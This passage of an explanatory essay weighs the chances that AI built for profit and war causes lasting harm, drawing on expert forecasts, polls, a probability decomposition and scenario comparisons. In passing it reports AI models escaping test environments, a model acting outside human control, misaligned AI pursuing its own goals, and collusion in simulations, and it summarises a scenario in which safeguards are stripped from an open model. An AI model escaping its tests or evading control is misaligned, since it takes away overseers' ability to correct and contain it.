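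GPS disproves the idea that a military technology must stay military, and the laser ban shows that great powers sometimes give up a weapon before using it widely. But neither example shows how likely either outcome is for AI.

A deeper objection is that AI could leave the public with less power to press for limits. American opposition to the Vietnam War grew partly because the government was drafting young men, and an army of drones would need far fewer of them. If gradual disempowerment also made governments less dependent on citizens' work and taxes, a campaign like the one against landmines would have less influence over them, and anyone judging by past successes would underestimate the risk.

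In October a poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty on AI weapons, and a large majority of governments voted for talks. A veto power that existed decades before the AI they want to control stopped them in Geneva.

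## Forecasts, surveys and comparison with other futures

The main recent surveys cover parts of the scenario, such as deadly accidents, authoritarian rule, inequality and faster wars. None includes a question about how likely AI built for profit and war is to do lasting harm around the world. Many experts expect serious harm from AI, but most think a global catastrophe is unlikely. Nobody can combine their answers into a probability for the whole scenario, because the questions use different dates and definitions of harm.

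### Expert forecasts

The most useful forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

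For one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then.

This threshold is low for a dystopia. The missile strike on the school in Minab killed more than three times as many people, so it would count if AI had caused it. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A power cut caused by bad software doesn't require an AI with a narrow objective. The question also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as a million unfair loans.

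The median expert also sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would bring the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to at least four. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of elections and economic crises, which can also destroy a democracy.

LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall forecasts and the forecasts that four leading AI models made for a similar question on 10 September.

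| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models disagreed. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. These figures deserve some attention because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But no benchmark can yet test forecasts for 2050, and four models trained on much the same text provide less evidence than four independent forecasters would.

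The rapid scenario may deserve more weight than the experts gave it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But these forecasts were about what AI can do, and someone who got that wrong could still be right about how well society copes.

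People can expect AI to cause harm and still expect it to be good overall. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and most people would still rather have them. In LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters, but only 42% of the public, expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

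### Competition, power and inequality

Researchers at MIT studied the causes of the dystopia more directly in late 2025, when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts' five most severe risks for the next five years included competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, reports that they considered national security, finance and information the three most vulnerable sectors. They thought that users and other affected people were the most vulnerable, and that developers and governments were mainly responsible for reducing the risks.

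This fits the scenario well, but a sector can be vulnerable even if AI doesn't have narrow aims there. Criminals attack banks, for example, because banks have money. The study is more relevant to the fourth claim, that the harm lasts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a comment that the centralisation of power may be the most persistent risk, because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

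An older and much larger survey, by Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, asked 2,778 AI researchers directly about inequality in late 2023. A journal published the results in October 2025. More than half thought that authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. But people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, and these answers are now three years old.

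### What security specialists expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the government, typically for ten years. The sample may over-represent people already worried about AI, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and the work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI weapons.

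Among respondents, 62% put AI speeding up decisions beyond human command in their top three military risks. That is how the war starts in the military version of the dystopia. But they disagreed about AI's overall effect on conflict. Some 23% expected new conflict between great powers, 19% expected more regional wars, 15% expected no significant change and 32% were unsure.

Respondents were more worried about what enemies would do with AI than about their own side's systems. While 72% placed adversarial misuse among the top three threats, 39% included the possibility that people would gradually cede agency to AI. Some respondents connected the profit motive to defence, fearing that officials with little technical knowledge would rely on companies' claims and let those companies shape policy.

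The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over ten million people before 2050. Many respondents evidently imagine a loss of control that falls well short of disaster. The question about control could cover anything from a global takeover to one agent escaping from a test, and several models broke out of their test environments during the summer of 2026. That breadth may help explain why the middle half of the answers on control ranged from 15% to 75%.

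Almost all respondents (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% supported a ban on autonomous systems that kill without human authorisation. Similarly, in the history of arms control, states have more readily given up weapons they didn't expect to need.

### What the public expects

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, with the share higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

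About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave promoting innovation that much importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither, the most common answer.

In another poll, conducted between 13 and 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked American adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. Of those polled, 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71% said yes to making scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% said yes to both. These people seem to hold something like the weaker version of the first claim, in which the same companies do good and harm. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government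 will ensure AI is used appropriately* also reports that majorities across age groups and education levels had little faith in government policy.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled Americans on military AI in late February, the week Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. It found that 79% wanted a person to always make the final decision before any lethal force is used. Support was equally strong in both parties.

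These polls measure what people want more than what they expect to happen. They are some evidence against the fourth claim, since a government that restricted AI would have many voters on its side. But the polls don't show how much voters would give up for those restrictions. Having a human approve each strike in a few seconds would also technically meet the demand of the 79%.

### Building an estimate from the four claims

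No survey covers the whole scenario, so anyone who wants a probability for it has to estimate one. The simplest method is to multiply the chances of the four claims, as before, but with a different number for each. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Claim | Sceptic | Running total | Believer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives steer AI towards profit and war | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
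| The systems become narrow in aim | 50% | 40% | 80% | 72% |
| This causes wide harm | 40% | 16% | 60% | 43.2% |
| The harm lasts | 20% | 3.2% | 50% | 21.6% |

The believer's final figure is almost seven times the sceptic's, although they nearly agree about incentives. They disagree most about whether the harm would last, where the believer's estimate is 2.5 times the sceptic's. New evidence about how easily people can reverse the damage would therefore do more to settle their argument than another study of military budgets.

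Both would also have to agree on a date and on what counts as wide harm. The third number should be much higher if 50 deaths are enough than if the harm has to reach most of the world.

Researchers have used the same method, splitting a question into steps, for other AI risks. This makes it easier to see where people disagree, but doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes superforecasters assessing an argument about power-seeking AI one premise at a time. They generally gave lower probabilities than the argument's author did, even after studying the arguments in some depth.

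A common objection is that this method makes estimates too low, because people tend to treat the steps as independent when one cause may make several of them more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fierce AI race, in which each of four claims has a 90% chance of being true, and a 50% chance of a calmer world, in which each has a 30% chance. Each claim has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The correct probability that all four are true is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, or about 33%.

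Careful conditioning avoids this mistake. If the first claim is true, a race becomes more likely, so the second claim's chance rises to 75%. The chances of the third and fourth rise to 84% and 88%, and multiplying all four gives the correct 33%. But few people can adjust their guesses this accurately in their heads.

The method also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. AI could cause equally lasting harm without any narrow objective if it made most workers unnecessary. If the sceptic thinks this has a 10% chance of happening when the first route does not, the total rises from 3.2% to about 13%.

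The estimate can also be too high, because each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it more convincing. Somebody who has just read about a pension fund's AI agent and a faulty radar may find the dystopia easy to imagine and give every step too high a probability. Multiplying the probabilities at least forces that person to notice how many things have to go wrong.

### How the futures compare

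The profit and war versions differ enough to need separate rows in a comparison with the rival futures.

| Future | Mechanism | Evidence so far | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI narrowly built for profit | Buyers reward returns and ignore other costs | Small effects in training, collusion in simulations | Usually moderate | Fairly good while regulators have power |
| AI narrowly built for war | Rivals remove checks to act faster | Faster targeting, escalation in simulations | Up to nuclear war | Poor once a war starts |
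| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Mostly theory | Loss of influence, possibly of livelihood | Poor once people lose their leverage |
| Broad benefit | AI speeds up science and people share the gains | Cancer screening, protein structures | A large gain | Cures last, but fair sharing may not |
| Ordinary regulated technology | Slow adoption gives laws time to adapt | Circuit breakers, cautious banks | Limited harm | Good |
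| Misaligned general AI | A system pursues its own goals against everyone's wishes | Escapes from tests, misbehaviour after bad training | Up to extinction | Possibly none |
| Seizure of power | A small group uses obedient AI to take control | No known case | Very high | Poor if rulers no longer need soldiers |

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates a similar set of futures. Wars involving AI get high severity and moderate plausibility. Lasting totalitarian rule gets moderate to high severity but low plausibility. A third group, which Martin calls decay, gets high plausibility but only low to moderate severity, because there is no obvious path from these failures to the end of civilisation. Martin admits that the ratings are based on intuition, but it is sensible to treat the profit dystopia as more likely and less deadly than the war dystopia.

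Two of Martin's decay stories closely resemble the profit version. In *Misaligned Metrics*, competing companies rush out profitable but unreliable systems, which then make mistakes in medicine, finance and diplomacy. This scenario requires only careless buyers. In *Unchallengeable Monopoly*, a single company uses its early lead to crush competitors and manipulates the media to escape regulation, which explains how the harm could last.

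The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates. In the slow scenario, *Plateau*, AI never becomes very general, and small, specialised models spread to phones and local communities. One of its two endings is among the happiest in the set, so narrow AI can turn out well. But in this scenario AI progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened. Experts in LEAP's eighth survey gave a combined 35% probability to AI mattering more than electricity by 2040.

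There is more evidence for broad benefit than pessimists sometimes allow. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, say that AI could help rivals cooperate through better translation and new ways to make commitments that others can trust. AI-driven scientific progress could also make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, so broad benefit depends on how people use AI as well as on how capable it is.

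### Where the futures overlap

These futures aren't mutually exclusive, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. A country could have excellent cancer screening, exploitative lending and reckless military AI in the same year. One future can also lead to another. A company racing for profit might skip the tests that would have revealed a misaligned model, and a general might use an army's obedient drones to seize power.

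*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes futures in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone. It classifies them by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The story about states does not depend on a superintelligence with goals of its own. In it, rival governments program limits into huge fleets of drones, so that crossing a border triggers an automatic attack. Each attack crosses another limit, and leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak.

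In Critch and Tsimerman's story with no intent to kill, machines become the main producers and consumers, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest but no longer have any economic or political power, and most of them starve. The profit motive leads to gradual disempowerment and then to extinction. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility and don't say how likely it is. It depends on robots gaining legal rights and taking over almost all work within a few years.

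The futures differ in who is willing and able to switch the system off. The owner of an over-specialised system can do it, but will lose money or a battle. If a general AI is misaligned, its owner may try to switch it off and fail. After a seizure of power, the owner doesn't want to switch it off and nobody else can.

The differences matter because a remedy for one future can make another worse. Goertzel's plan to spread AGI across many owners would make it harder for one company to dominate. But in the other ending of *Plateau*, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful model that anyone can download. Uncensored versions soon spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of cyberattacks. Restricting such models to a few companies would reduce that danger, but in one ending of *Big AI*, another scenario in the set, a handful of firms are so powerful that even governments can't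 challenge them.
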